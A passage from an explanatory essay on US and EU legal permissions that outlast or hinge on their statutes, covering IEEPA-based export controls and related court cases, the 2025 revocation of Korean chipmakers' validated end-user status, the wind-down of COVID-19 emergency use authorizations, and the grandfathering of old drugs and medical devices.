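Bush's order gave IEEPA's penalty section precedence over any conflicting regulation, which in 2001 mostly meant smaller fines. Before inflation adjustments, the maximum civil fine for breaching a national security control was $100,000 under the 1979 Act and $10,000 under IEEPA. Congress raised IEEPA's maximum in 2006 and again in 2007. The 2007 maximum, $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, was higher than the 1979 Act's.

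IEEPA also limited the order, because the President normally cannot use it to block donations of food, clothing and medicine meant to relieve suffering. The 1979 Act had given Commerce's export agents police powers, such as making arrests and carrying firearms. IEEPA has no such provision, so the agents had to work as special deputies of the US Marshals Service until Congress restored their powers in 2010.

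The courts were a more serious difficulty. Micei International, a Macedonian company, sold sporting goods and military supplies. In 2008 Commerce charged it with breaking the export regulations in transactions in 2003. Commerce won by default, fined Micei $126,000 and suspended its export privileges for five years. The department told Micei that it could appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 15 days, because the 1979 Act sent challenges to such penalties straight to that court, and Micei did so.

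Neither side had questioned the D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction, but the judges ordered the parties to address it at the hearing. Federal courts can hear only the cases Congress has authorized them to hear, and the provision that sent these appeals to the D.C. Circuit had expired in 2001 with the rest of the Export Administration Act. The general savings statute did not preserve jurisdiction because Micei's alleged violations came two years after the expiry. Commerce's brief relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency actions, an argument Judge Griffith called "surprising (and wrong, too)".

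The only remaining basis for the court's jurisdiction was the President's order, which can be read as keeping the whole act in force, including the provision on appeals. But under the Constitution only Congress can decide which cases the lower federal courts hear, and IEEPA doesn't mention their jurisdiction, so it could not have given the President that power. In July 2010, more than a year after Micei had filed, the judges transferred its challenge to the federal district court in Washington, where most lawsuits against agencies begin. Commerce had deleted the faulty instruction from its regulations a month earlier.

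The government's defeat was fairly narrow. The judges did not cancel the fine or the suspension, and they remarked that IEEPA "might very well" let the President keep many of the substantive export rules. The ruling did not harm companies with valid export licences, but Micei lost a year and a direct route to an appeals court.

### The grin without the cat

Seven years before *Micei*, the same court had given effect to another expired provision of the act, section 12(c), which made export licence applications confidential. In July 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which wanted to know who was selling sensitive technology to whom, asked Commerce for records of all applications since January 1995 to export dual-use goods to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, but the department released only totals.

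US freedom-of-information law lets an agency withhold records that are "specifically exempted from disclosure by statute". The group pointed out that no such statute was in force when the exporters applied or when it requested the records.

Judge Rogers, writing for the majority, found this logic attractively simple but too formal. The exemption exists so that Congress, not an agency, makes the basic decision about what stays secret, and in her view Congress had done so. Every export control statute since 1949 had contained a confidentiality rule. Congress had also passed IEEPA expecting presidents to use it to continue export controls when those statutes lapsed, and it knew that their orders had always kept the rule. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the same result in 2001.

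Judge Randolph dissented, summing up his colleagues' position as "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." He compared the majority's idea of an intention that survives its own law to the Cheshire Cat's grin, which remained after the cat had gone. IEEPA never mentions the export act. The 1977 committee report does, but it deals only with continuing the regulations, and neither a regulation nor an executive order is a statute.

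The majority could also point to the backdated renewal of 2000, which Congress passed while the lawsuit was pending. Senator Gramm said it would make the confidentiality rule cover the lapse "as if there had been no interruption of authority". Representative Gilman was less sure that the final wording did so. The act had expired again two weeks before the district judge ruled for Commerce on 4 September 2001.

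The two decisions are hard to reconcile. In *Micei*, the D.C. Circuit explained that *Wisconsin Project* had concerned only whether Congress wanted the data kept secret, whereas a court needs an actual grant of jurisdiction. Senior Judge Williams joined the majority in both cases, so at least one judge saw no conflict. The cases also differ in practice, because Commerce can keep a file closed on its own but cannot give a court power to hear a case. Still, the freedom-of-information exemption expressly requires a "statute," and Congress tightened it in 1976 to limit officials' discretion. Randolph read the text better, though the majority gave a better account of what Congress would have wanted in 1999.

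### Can a sunset be an emergency?

Congress put an end date on export controls so that somebody would have to justify them again. A president who declares the end date an emergency uses Congress's own decision as the reason to override it. The lapse on 20 August 2001 was expected, since Congress had set the date the previous November and Bush signed his order before it arrived.

The substitute also shifted the burden of winning votes in Congress from supporters of the controls to opponents. Under a sunset clause, supporters need a majority in both houses to keep a power. Once the President had declared the emergency, opponents could end the controls only with a law that the President would sign, or with two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Randolph thought it absurd that the executive could revive expired legislation "by the stroke of a pen".

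The reply is that Congress knew about this use of substitute authority and allowed it. A House committee described the practice in 1977, before the 1979 Act existed. Presidents then relied on it in every lapse, and Congress kept renewing the act with another sunset without prohibiting the practice. In 2000 it also backdated the act to cover the gap. The majority in *Wisconsin Project* added that the lapses came from difficult disputes that had nothing to do with the secrecy of export data. The lapses probably weren't a decision to end the controls in general either, because Congress was divided over how strict they should be.

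The reply is convincing on whether the controls were lawful, but weaker on how long they could continue this way. The only direct evidence of what Congress expected in 1977 is one committee's report. The Senate's report does not discuss the point, and the two houses issued no joint report. The committee wrote of a "lapse", which describes a gap of five days better than one of 17 years. Congress's inaction is also poor evidence of consent, because an objection would need two-thirds of each house.

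By then, the sunset no longer determined whether an exporter needed a licence. It affected only fairly minor matters, such as the size of fines, the powers of agents and which court heard an appeal. These changes inconvenienced the government, but evidently not enough to force a vote. A president who tried to replace Section 702 by order would have a harder time, because Congress is fighting over the surveillance itself and no committee has invited the President to act.

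### How the 2018 Act took over the old licences

Congress's replacement for the lapsed statute, the Export Control Reform Act, became law on 13 August 2018. Its drafters had to deal with thousands of licences that depended on an executive order, which in turn depended on a declared emergency. The transition provisions are in 50 U.S.C. § 4826.

Under subsection (a), all regulations, orders, licences and other administrative actions in effect on that day continue "according to their terms" until officials modify or revoke them under the new act. A licence due to end in 2020 therefore still ended in 2020, but from August 2018 Commerce supervised it under the new law. Unlike section 404, which has no successor law, the clause did not need to keep the old act in force for the old licences.

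By 2018 the 1979 Act had been out of force for 17 years, so a clause that preserved only licences granted "under the 1979 Act" might have preserved almost nothing. Subsection (a) therefore refers to the act "as continued in effect pursuant to" IEEPA, and separately covers anything done under the regulations. Subsection (b) protects pending licence applications and any court or agency proceedings that had already begun, so no company would have to start again as Micei did.

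Penalties no longer depend on IEEPA either. Fergusson and colleagues report new maximums of $1 million and 20 years in prison for each criminal violation, and $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for a civil violation.

The national emergency continued after the 2018 Act became law on 13 August. The President had signed a notice on 8 August renewing it for another year because Congress "has not renewed" the 1979 Act, and the Federal Register published the notice on the day the new act became law. Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018) reproduces the text. *International Trade Compliance Update* (2019) reported a different reason for the emergency a year later. The 2018 Act had left in force three sections of the 1979 Act, on sanctions for illicit trade in weapons technology and similar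 offences, and the President was to carry them out under IEEPA.

The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) gives the same reason, and the House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026) records another renewal this August. The emergency Bush declared over an expiring law is now 25 years old and has continued for eight years since that law was replaced.

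### Losing a permission while the law stands

During the years without a statute, no exporter lost a licence because of the lapse. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, lost a far more valuable permission in 2025, when the export statute was permanent and in force.

The permission was *validated end-user* status, which Commerce created in 2007 as an alternative to the individual licences American suppliers normally need to ship controlled equipment to chip plants in China. This general authorization names approved plants and lists what suppliers may send them. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and other agencies decides which plants to approve. In October 2023 Commerce widened the status of the Samsung and SK Hynix plants, with no end date, to cover almost everything under its export rules. The exceptions included extreme ultraviolet equipment, which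 prints the finest patterns on chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Authorizations Expanded for Chinese Facilities of Korean Companies* reports Commerce's explanation that the change would let the companies continue operating in China.

On 29 August 2025 Commerce announced that it was withdrawing the status. *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, calls the status a "Biden-era loophole" and says removing it puts the companies on a par with competitors who need licences. The programme was 18 years old, though its generous terms for these plants dated from the Biden administration.

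The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed three names from the list: Samsung's plant, SK Hynix's plant and a Dalian factory that SK Hynix had bought from Intel but was still listed under Intel's name. Commerce published the rule on 2 September, and it took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. The companies had no right to comment beforehand because the 2018 Act exempts export rules from the usual consultation.

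The bureau expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year, at 29.7 minutes each, or 495 hours of work. This estimate covers only the time to fill in the forms, not the wait for a decision or the risk of denial.

The companies could use the 120 days to apply for replacement licences, and officials indicated that they might approve what existing plants needed to keep operating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security issued order closing Validated End-User programme* (2025). The day before the deadline, The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that both companies had received an annual licence instead. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, got one for its plant in Nanjing, and Cao's *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (2025) quotes a statement that the plant's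 suppliers would not need their own licences. So the flood of applications may never have come, and on the last day of 2025 the practical difference looked small.

Annual licences give officials more control than the old status, which let the companies carry on until officials decided to stop them. Now the companies have to apply every year, and officials can stop them by not answering. In early November, SK Hynix was negotiating its 2027 licence to maintain the Dalian plant, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). It also wanted a separate licence to install machines in an empty cleanroom it had built there in 2023. Commerce had said in August 2025 that it would not license equipment to expand or upgrade plants in China. SK Hynix argued that filling a room it already had was not expansion. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, held to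 the department's position at a meeting in late October, but the department had not formally refused the licence.

The companies' American investments are part of the same negotiation. SK Hynix's US subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip plants in New York and says it needs more output from Dalian to help pay for them. Its executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. The company would have had much less to ask for if its status had been open-ended.

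If the 2027 licence were refused, the machines already in Dalian could keep running, but the company would lose access to the controlled American equipment it needs to maintain them. The plant would decline as its spare parts ran out.

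## Approvals tied to an emergency declaration: COVID-19 emergency use authorizations

The US government is ending the emergency declarations that its COVID-19 emergency use authorizations depend on. As a result, the authorizations for well over a hundred tests, along with masks, ventilators and other equipment, will end automatically on 26 December 2026. The government does this without naming any of the products, whereas Commerce had to name each plant in a rule when it withdrew the Korean chipmakers' status.

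A new medicine, test or medical device usually needs approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell it. In an emergency, the FDA can issue an *emergency use authorization* (EUA) under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows an unapproved product or an unapproved use of an approved one. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and no adequate approved alternative can be available. Section 564 itself has no end date.

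### From threat to product

The FDA cannot start this process by itself. Every EUA needs two earlier decisions by cabinet members.

1. *The determination.* A cabinet secretary finds a threat. The Secretary of Homeland Security can find a risk of attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, or identify such an agent as a material threat to the country. The Secretary of Defense, now called the Secretary of War, can find a military emergency. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) can find a public health emergency that affects national security or Americans abroad. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough.
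2. *The declaration.* On the basis of that finding, the HHS Secretary declares that circumstances justify the emergency use of a class of products, such as tests for a particular virus.
3. *The authorization.* The FDA may then authorize individual products in that class.

HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) is a recent example. On 15 July the Secretary of War determined that American forces faced a heightened risk of attack. On 31 August the HHS Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., declared that this justified the emergency use of drugs for severe pain in casualties, so the FDA can now authorize particular drugs. The notice gives start dates for both decisions but no end dates.

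For COVID-19, the HHS Secretary made the determination on 4 February 2020 and issued the first of four declarations, for diagnostic tests, the same day. Declarations followed for respirators on 2 March, other medical devices on 24 March, and drugs and biological products, including vaccines, on 27 March. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists all four with their dates. In the terms of the Road Camera Act, each declaration is a mandate and each EUA is an authorization under it.

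### The emergency that ended in May 2023

The better-known COVID-19 emergency was a separate one. The HHS Secretary declared it in January 2020 under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, and it ended on 11 May 2023. That declaration helped the department make grants, sign contracts and support investigations into the disease. It did not give the FDA power to issue EUAs, according to the FDA's *FAQs* on the end of the emergency.

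A section 319 emergency ends after 90 days unless the Secretary extends it, so HHS had to renew the COVID-19 emergency every three months for more than three years. A section 564 declaration, by contrast, generally continues without renewal until the Secretary terminates it.

Even specialists were confused about what the end of the section 319 emergency meant for EUAs. *For SARS-CoV-2, clearing the air on EUA tests* (Albert, 2023) describes how Roche Diagnostics customers worried that their laboratories would have to switch to fully cleared tests in May 2023, and a company scientist had to reassure them. The FDA also kept issuing new EUAs. On 22 March 2024, ten months after the emergency ended, it authorized Pemgarda, a drug that helps prevent COVID-19 in people with weakened immune systems.

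Some devices did lose the protection they had during the pandemic, when the FDA published policies of not enforcing some of its usual rules for them. The policies covered by the FDA's wind-down plan are no longer in effect, according to its *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations for Medical Devices*. By the end of 2023, two companies selling similar equipment could therefore have been in different positions if one held an EUA and the other had relied on those policies.

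HHS's 2020 determination under section 564 found that there was a public health emergency, but the department planned to let a separate emergency declaration for the same virus expire in May 2023. On 15 March 2023, the Secretary amended the section 564 finding to an emergency "or a significant potential for" one. This allowed HHS to announce that the crisis phase was over without contradicting the basis for the EUAs, which was presumably the purpose.

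The Secretary also chose to amend the old determination instead of withdrawing it and making a new one. The four declarations referred to the determination of 4 February 2020, so amending it meant that HHS did not have to reissue them or the hundreds of EUAs that depended on them. The FDA was still relying on the amended determination in January 2026, when it published *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19* (2026).

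A third law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, lets the HHS Secretary protect people who make or administer emergency products from lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct. This protection does not depend on either of the other declarations. In December 2024 the Secretary extended it to the end of 2029 in HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024).

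| Legal act on COVID-19 | What it allows | How it ends | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 emergency | Grants, contracts, investigations | After 90 days unless the Secretary extends it | 11 May 2023 |
| Three section 564 declarations for devices | EUAs for tests, respirators and other devices | When the Secretary terminates them | 26 December 2026 |
| Section 564 declaration for drugs and biologics | EUAs for medicines and vaccines | When the Secretary terminates it | 29 June 2027 |
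| PREP Act declaration | Protection from lawsuits | On its stated date, which the Secretary can extend | 31 December 2029 |

### Ending the declarations

On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified the emergency use of COVID-19 products. The device declarations end 180 days later, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026), and the drug declaration ends after one year. When each declaration ends, the EUAs issued under it stop being valid, and the FDA can no longer issue new ones under it.

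HHS gave two main reasons for ending the COVID-19 emergency use authorizations. It said that approved treatments are now widely available (*HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, 2026, on the law firm blog Big Molecule Watch) and that people rely less on emergency products than they used to (Respiratory Therapy).

The law requires the Secretary to give advance notice in the Federal Register before ending the declarations, long enough for companies and hospitals to deal properly with their remaining stock of unapproved products. When the product is approved and only the use is unapproved, the notice must allow time to deal with the labels and leaflets. The law requires only a "reasonable period", so HHS itself chose the 180 days and the year.

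The wind-down period comes before the mandate ends, whereas Section 702 surveillance got its extra time after its statute had expired. The FDA therefore keeps all its powers while companies wind down, and until the last day it can change the conditions of an EUA or revoke one if a test turns out to be unreliable.

An EUA can also end by revocation, which applies to one product at a time. The FDA can revoke an EUA if the emergency circumstances no longer exist, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public health or safety requires it. In 2025 the FDA revoked the EUAs for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines (*Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products*, 2025), so the June 2027 date does not affect them.

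### What can continue afterward

Section 564(f)(2) makes an exception for patients who received an unapproved product while the declaration was in force. The EUA remains effective for each of them for as long as the patient's doctor finds continued use necessary. The exception is very narrow, but it has no fixed end. It matters little for a five-day course of pills but could matter for years to somebody who takes Pemgarda regularly, if the manufacturer keeps making it. The rule does not require anybody to supply the drug.

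The arrangement for devices is weaker. In August 2026, the FDA repeated in its *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* that it "does not intend to object" if a company keeps distributing a device after the declaration ends, provided the company has applied for ordinary marketing authorization, the FDA accepted the application before the end date, and the FDA has not yet made a final decision on it.

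The second condition could exclude companies that file close to the deadline. A test maker that files on 23 December has submitted in time, but if the FDA accepts the application in January, the policy does not cover the company, and it would have to stop selling the test until the FDA authorizes it.

A company that qualifies still has no EUA. The FDA is using *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it chooses not to act against conduct that lacks a legal basis. The policy comes from guidance that the FDA finalized in March 2023 and could change. A hospital that buys that company's test in January 2027 is relying on the FDA to keep the policy, although reversing it would make it hard for the agency to get companies to cooperate in the next pandemic.

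Tests that already have ordinary marketing authorization can stay on the market without any of this, because their permission never depended on the declaration.

### How many products

The December date affects many tests. The FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostics Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs)* listed 71 antibody and similar immune-response tests in August 2026. A separate list, the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostics EUAs*, had more than a hundred tests and sample kits for detecting the virus's genetic material. These figures exclude home antigen tests, ventilators and masks.

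The December date will change less than the number of listed tests suggests. The FDA has updated only one of the 71 antibody entries since the end of 2022. Mount Sinai's entry, for example, has not changed since its laboratory got the EUA on 15 April 2020. Many of these tests have probably been out of use for years, and for them the December date will only remove an outdated entry from the list.

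The drug list is much shorter, and a larger share of it still matters. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* still lists six COVID-19 products.

| Drug | Emergency use | Ordinary approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pemgarda | Prevention in people aged 12 or over with weakened immune systems | None |
| Gohibic | Adults in hospital who have just gone on a ventilator or an artificial lung | None |
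| Lagevrio | High-risk adults who cannot use other treatments | None |
| Kineret | Certain adults in hospital with pneumonia | For other diseases |
| Paxlovid | High-risk patients from age 12 | For COVID-19 in high-risk adults |
| Baricitinib | Children in hospital, aged 2 to 17 | For COVID-19 in adults in hospital |

The end of the EUA matters least for the last three, because American doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use. A 15-year-old at high risk could still get Paxlovid in July 2027, though an insurer might be less willing to pay. For the first three, new patients will not be able to get the drug after the EUA ends unless the company wins approval first.

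### Do these emergencies become permanent?

An EUA can last only as long as the emergency declaration behind it, but nothing requires that declaration to end. Critics of emergency powers often warn that temporary measures without an end date become permanent, and they could cite many examples from the FDA's list of other current EUAs.

In early December 2026 that list still included tests authorized under declarations for the H7N9 strain of bird flu (April 2013), the MERS coronavirus (May 2013), Ebola (August 2014) and Zika (February 2016). Declarations for nerve agent poisoning (2017), severe bleeding in combat (2018) and mpox (2022) were also in force. The H7N9 declaration, the oldest, has lasted more than 13 years, about twice as long as the COVID-19 declarations will.

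The H7N9 case is the critics' best evidence. In July 2024 the HHS Secretary amended the 2013 determination to cover every influenza A virus with pandemic potential. The 2013 declaration and tests stayed the same but now depended on a threat that will probably never go away. The Secretary had amended the COVID-19 determination in the same way sixteen months earlier. If officials can widen the threat whenever the original one fades, the requirement to find a threat does little to limit how long a declaration lasts.

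Some EUAs also seem to be no longer needed. In 2017 the FDA authorized a 2 mg atropine injector for nerve agent poisoning, and in July 2018 it approved one made by the same company for the same patients. The EUA is still in effect, although the law allows an EUA only where there is no adequate approved alternative. Perhaps it covers stock that the government bought before the approval. Two other EUAs, for anthrax, date from 2011. The FDA says that measures it and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took in 2016 removed the need for the main one, which allowed mass distribution of the antibiotic doxycycline, yet its page still describes the termination of both as a future step.

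The argument for keeping these declarations in force is that the diseases have not gone away. Ebola and MERS outbreaks start with little warning, and laboratories need a test they can legally use on the first day. A company has little reason to pay for full approval of a test that it might sell to a few dozen laboratories every few years. On this view, a declaration is an easy way to keep rare tools available, and the FDA does update some of their authorizations. It reissued the one for the CDC's MERS test in June 2024 and amended one for an Ebola test in 2023. Under the 2018 combat declaration, it authorized a second freeze-dried plasma product in August 2024, which it could not have done if that declaration had expired after, say, five years.

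Three Zika antibody tests that began with EUAs obtained normal marketing authorization in 2019. Other EUAs have ended. In February 2023 the FDA announced the end of one for an enterovirus test in *Termination of Authorization of Emergency Use of an In Vitro Diagnostic* (2023), and the COVID-19 declarations are now ending too.

Some of these emergencies do end, but a declaration lasts until a Secretary decides to end it. Continued medical need explains why the Ebola tests remain authorized much better than it explains why the atropine injector does. The FDA may revoke an EUA when an approved alternative arrives, but it can also leave the EUA in place, which takes no work. An end date would force somebody to review the list, but a useful test could disappear because a busy department missed the deadline.

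Ending a declaration has drawbacks too, and Pemgarda is the clearest example. HHS justified the terminations partly by the availability of approved treatments, but Pemgarda prevents infection in people whose bodies are unlikely to respond well to a vaccine. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists only treatments among its approved drugs. If the company does not win approval by 29 June 2027, a transplant patient who had a first dose that spring can continue with a doctor's support, but one who has a transplant in July cannot start. The declaration covers all COVID-19 drugs and biological products together, so the Secretary could not have exempted Pemgarda alone. He would have to postpone the end for all of them or make a new declaration for preventive drugs only.

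## Grandfathering: medicines and devices approved under older rules

When legislators replace an old law with a stricter one, they often exempt existing products from the new rules, a practice lawyers call *grandfathering*. This is more lenient than HHS's treatment of emergency COVID-19 products.

Grandfathering exempts a product from a new law, often with no end date and sometimes when the product has no permission at all, whereas a savings clause keeps an old permission in force until it runs out. Suppose that in 2027 the country with the Road Camera Act passes a stricter act requiring every camera to blur passengers' faces. A savings clause would let the toll company use its old licence until 30 November 2028. If the new act instead exempted every camera installed before 2027, the company's forty cameras could record faces until they wore out. The company would have a good reason to keep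 repairing them, and somebody would eventually have to decide whether a camera with a new lens and new software still counted as one installed before 2027.

### Two exemptions in American drug law

A federal law of 1906 banned the sale of adulterated or mislabelled medicines but let companies sell new ones without approval. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an early antibiotic dissolved in highly toxic diethylene glycol. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, under which the FDA had to approve a "new drug" for safety before anyone could sell it. The act exempted drugs already on sale, as long as their labels kept the same claims about how to use them.

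In 1962 Congress also demanded proof that a drug works, and it wrote a second exemption. FDA's *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011), a policy guide for its staff and for industry, sets out the terms. A drug escapes the effectiveness requirement only if its composition and labelling have not changed since 1962 and if, on the day before the amendments took effect:

1. companies were selling it in the United States,
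2. it did not count as a new drug under the law of the time, and
3. no application in effect covered it.

Under the third condition, a company that had asked the FDA to approve its drug as safe in, say, 1955 now had to prove that the drug worked, but a company that had skipped this step because it thought experts generally recognized its drug as safe might not have to. The Supreme Court removed much of this difference in 1973 by holding that an approval also covered copies of the approved drug, so the makers of copies lost the exemption too.

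The FDA had to look for evidence that the drugs it had already approved were effective. It hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts to evaluate more than 3,400 products. If the FDA finally judged a drug effective, the manufacturer still needed an approved application showing this. Drugs judged ineffective had to leave the market, along with their copies.

But a manufacturer could ask for a hearing on a negative finding, and the FDA let the product stay on sale until the proceeding ended. Some of these reviews were still open in 2011, almost half a century after the amendments. In nearly all of these open cases, the FDA had initially found the evidence inadequate and the manufacturer had asked for a hearing.

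### The same drug or the same ingredient?

Both exemptions depend on what "drug" means. If it means the active ingredient, anybody can skip FDA approval for a new pill made from a substance that was on sale in 1937. If it means the whole product, that pill is a new drug and needs approval, even though its ingredient is old.

The FDA has always argued that the exemption applies to the whole product, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1983. A product therefore loses its 1938 exemption if it "differs in any respect" from the version sold before the act, according to HHS's *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021). A new strength, an extra ingredient, a different route of administration or a new group of patients is enough to lose it. In FDA Law Blog's (2007) slightly looser summary of the test, the chemical composition, the uses and the other conditions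 of use must match. A company that claims the exemption has to prove it, and few could produce a recipe and label from 1937 that match what they sell now. The FDA thinks very few drugs on the market qualify.

The strict reading makes medical sense because a medicine's inactive ingredients can be dangerous. The sulfanilamide in the 1937 elixir was a real antibiotic, and the solvent killed the patients. In 1983 a company began selling E-Ferol, a vitamin E injection for premature babies. Such injections had existed since at least 1949, but E-Ferol contained more vitamin E and a fairly high concentration of two emulsifiers. Thirty-eight babies died and 43 were seriously injured, and later research suggested that the emulsifiers were probably responsible. Under a test based on the active ingredient, E-Ferol would have counted as an old medicine.

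### Thousands of drugs with no approval

E-Ferol had no exemption, but it was on sale because the FDA had for a time taken no action against new products that resembled pre-1962 drugs. Between 1938 and 1962, the agency had also let companies sell close copies of approved drugs without separate approval, and it had written many letters telling companies that their products were not new drugs. It revoked all those letters in 1968, but many of the drugs stayed on the market.

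By 2011 the FDA estimated that perhaps several thousand products, containing several hundred active ingredients, were being sold illegally without approval. Most of what people called grandfathered medicines therefore stayed on the market because the FDA chose not to enforce the approval requirement against them.

In June 2006 the FDA began a more systematic effort, the Unapproved Drugs Initiative. It encouraged manufacturers to apply for approval and gave priority to removing drugs that were dangerous, ineffective or fraudulent. It also targeted companies that had changed a formula just to avoid enforcement. Under the 2011 guide, the FDA might continue to tolerate unapproved drugs already on sale on 19 September 2011, but it could act immediately against any introduced later. In effect, the agency had created an informal kind of grandfathering for products that did not qualify for the legal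 kind.

HHS counted 45 actions under the initiative by 2021, which had led companies to withdraw hundreds of drugs. Seventeen of the 45 required only an informal request. Some of the actions targeted drugs with bad safety records. The FDA had learned of 21 deaths among children under two who had taken medicines containing the antihistamine carbinoxamine, and of 93 deaths associated with unapproved quinine. Approved versions of both drugs, including several generics, later took over the market.

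### Colchicine

Colchicine is a very old gout treatment, and for decades American companies sold cheap unapproved tablets of it. One manufacturer ran a one-week trial with 185 people, and in 2009 the FDA approved its version, Colcrys. The company got three years of market exclusivity for acute gout, and the FDA soon ordered the unapproved tablets off the market, according to RheumNow.

Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, paid 24 cents a pill for colchicine in 2008. It paid $4.20 in 2011 and $4.66 in 2015, after adjustment for inflation and rebates. Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020) reports these figures from a study by Natalie McCormick and colleagues, who also found that Medicaid's spending on the drug rose by 2,833 percent and attributed 58 percent of that increase to price.

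Competition did not bring the old price back. The Rheumatologist reports a unit cost of more than $4.74 in 2019, although over six companies were making generic colchicine by then. A tablet combining colchicine with probenecid, another gout drug, had stayed at about 70 cents throughout, so the cost of making colchicine cannot explain much of the rise.

The FDA had justified the approval partly by the new label, which warned that taking colchicine with certain other drugs could kill. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found no change afterward in how often doctors prescribed colchicine with the antibiotic clarithromycin or with cyclosporine, a transplant drug. They also found that the average patient's total monthly prescription bill rose from $418 to $651, as Medical Xpress (2015) reported. A later study of insurance data from 2007 to 2019, which UCLA Health summarizes, linked the price increase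 to lower use of the drug. The study had no control group, and its data did not show how severe each patient's gout was.

The FDA's own policy made a result like this likely. After approving the first version of an old drug, the agency normally gave unapproved rivals about one year before acting against them. In its guide's example, a second company needs two years to win approval, so the first has the market to itself for a year. The FDA hoped this would encourage companies to be the first to win approval.

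The FDA had handled levothyroxine, the standard thyroid hormone, differently from colchicine. In 1997 it declared all levothyroxine tablets new drugs and gave every manufacturer three years to get approval, later extended to four, because patients needed the medicine and had no adequate substitute. Levothyroxine now comes in branded and generic versions, and about 22 million Americans had prescriptions for it in 2024. Giving all sellers the same deadline seems a better way to end an exemption than rewarding whichever company finishes first, though levothyroxine's huge market must also have attracted competitors that colchicine's could not.

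### Withdrawal and return

On 20 November 2020 HHS announced that it was ending the initiative and withdrawing the FDA's guide. Karst (2020) noted in *In a Surprise Move, the Trump Administration Ends FDA’s “Unapproved Drugs Initiative”* that the announcement came from HHS rather than the FDA. HHS argued that the initiative had caused price spikes and shortages. In Citeline's *US FDA’s Unapproved Drug Initiative Nixed*, critics said the decision undermined the FDA's role in policing drug safety. HHS also suggested that the 1938 exemption might protect old active ingredients, which would have opened the market to many unapproved products.

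The next administration cancelled the notice on 27 May 2021. HHS said that the notice had misread the law and that the department had found no evidence that anyone had consulted or even warned the FDA. It also criticized the evidence on prices, which came from one study of 26 products that had not adjusted for inflation. That criticism is fair, but it does not apply to colchicine, whose price rose more than seventeenfold even after the researchers adjusted for inflation.

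The FDA did not reinstate the guide but promised a new one. Meanwhile, it continued to choose its enforcement targets by risk, so the old policy still applied to companies even though the document explaining it was gone.

Thyroid extract, made from dried pig thyroid glands, is a current example. Doctors have prescribed it since the late 19th century, and about 1.5 million Americans received prescriptions for it in 2024. AACE (2025), the association of American endocrinologists, notes that people consider it a "grandfathered" therapy, but the FDA has never approved it and classes it as an unapproved product. The agency worries that tablets from the same batch may contain different amounts of hormone.

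On 6 August 2025 the FDA wrote to manufacturers that it intended to act against the thyroid extract. The American Thyroid Association reported that the agency had suggested a 12-month switch to approved products. The association doesn't recommend the extract as a first choice but accepts that some patients do best on it. But by March 2026 the FDA was telling companies to expect draft guidance before August on the "conditions of continued enforcement discretion", along with advice on how to apply for approval (FDA 2026). APC, a pharmacy trade group, described this as a postponement in *FDA punts on ADT for now* (2026). The 12 months ended in August 2026, when patients still had the tablets. That month one company recalled one lot because testing had shown that the tablets might be too strong, according to the FDA's *Vitruvias Therapeutics, Inc Issues Nationwide Recall of One Lot of Thyroid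 Tablets* (2026).

### European devices with a moving deadline

The European Union gave older medical devices a limited time to meet stricter rules. To sell most devices above the lowest risk class, such as pacemakers and hip implants, a company needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national government to assess products. Until 2021 notified bodies worked under two directives from 1990 and 1993. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 replaced the directives and set stricter requirements, especially for clinical evidence. People in the industry call a device that still relies on the old rules a *legacy device*.

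| When the EU acted | What it decided |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The new regulation would apply from 26 May 2020, and legacy devices with old certificates could enter the market until 26 May 2024 at the latest |
| 2019 | Low-risk devices that would need a notified body for the first time got four extra years |
| 2020 | The start moved to 26 May 2021 because of COVID-19 |
| 2023 | The end moved to 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on risk |

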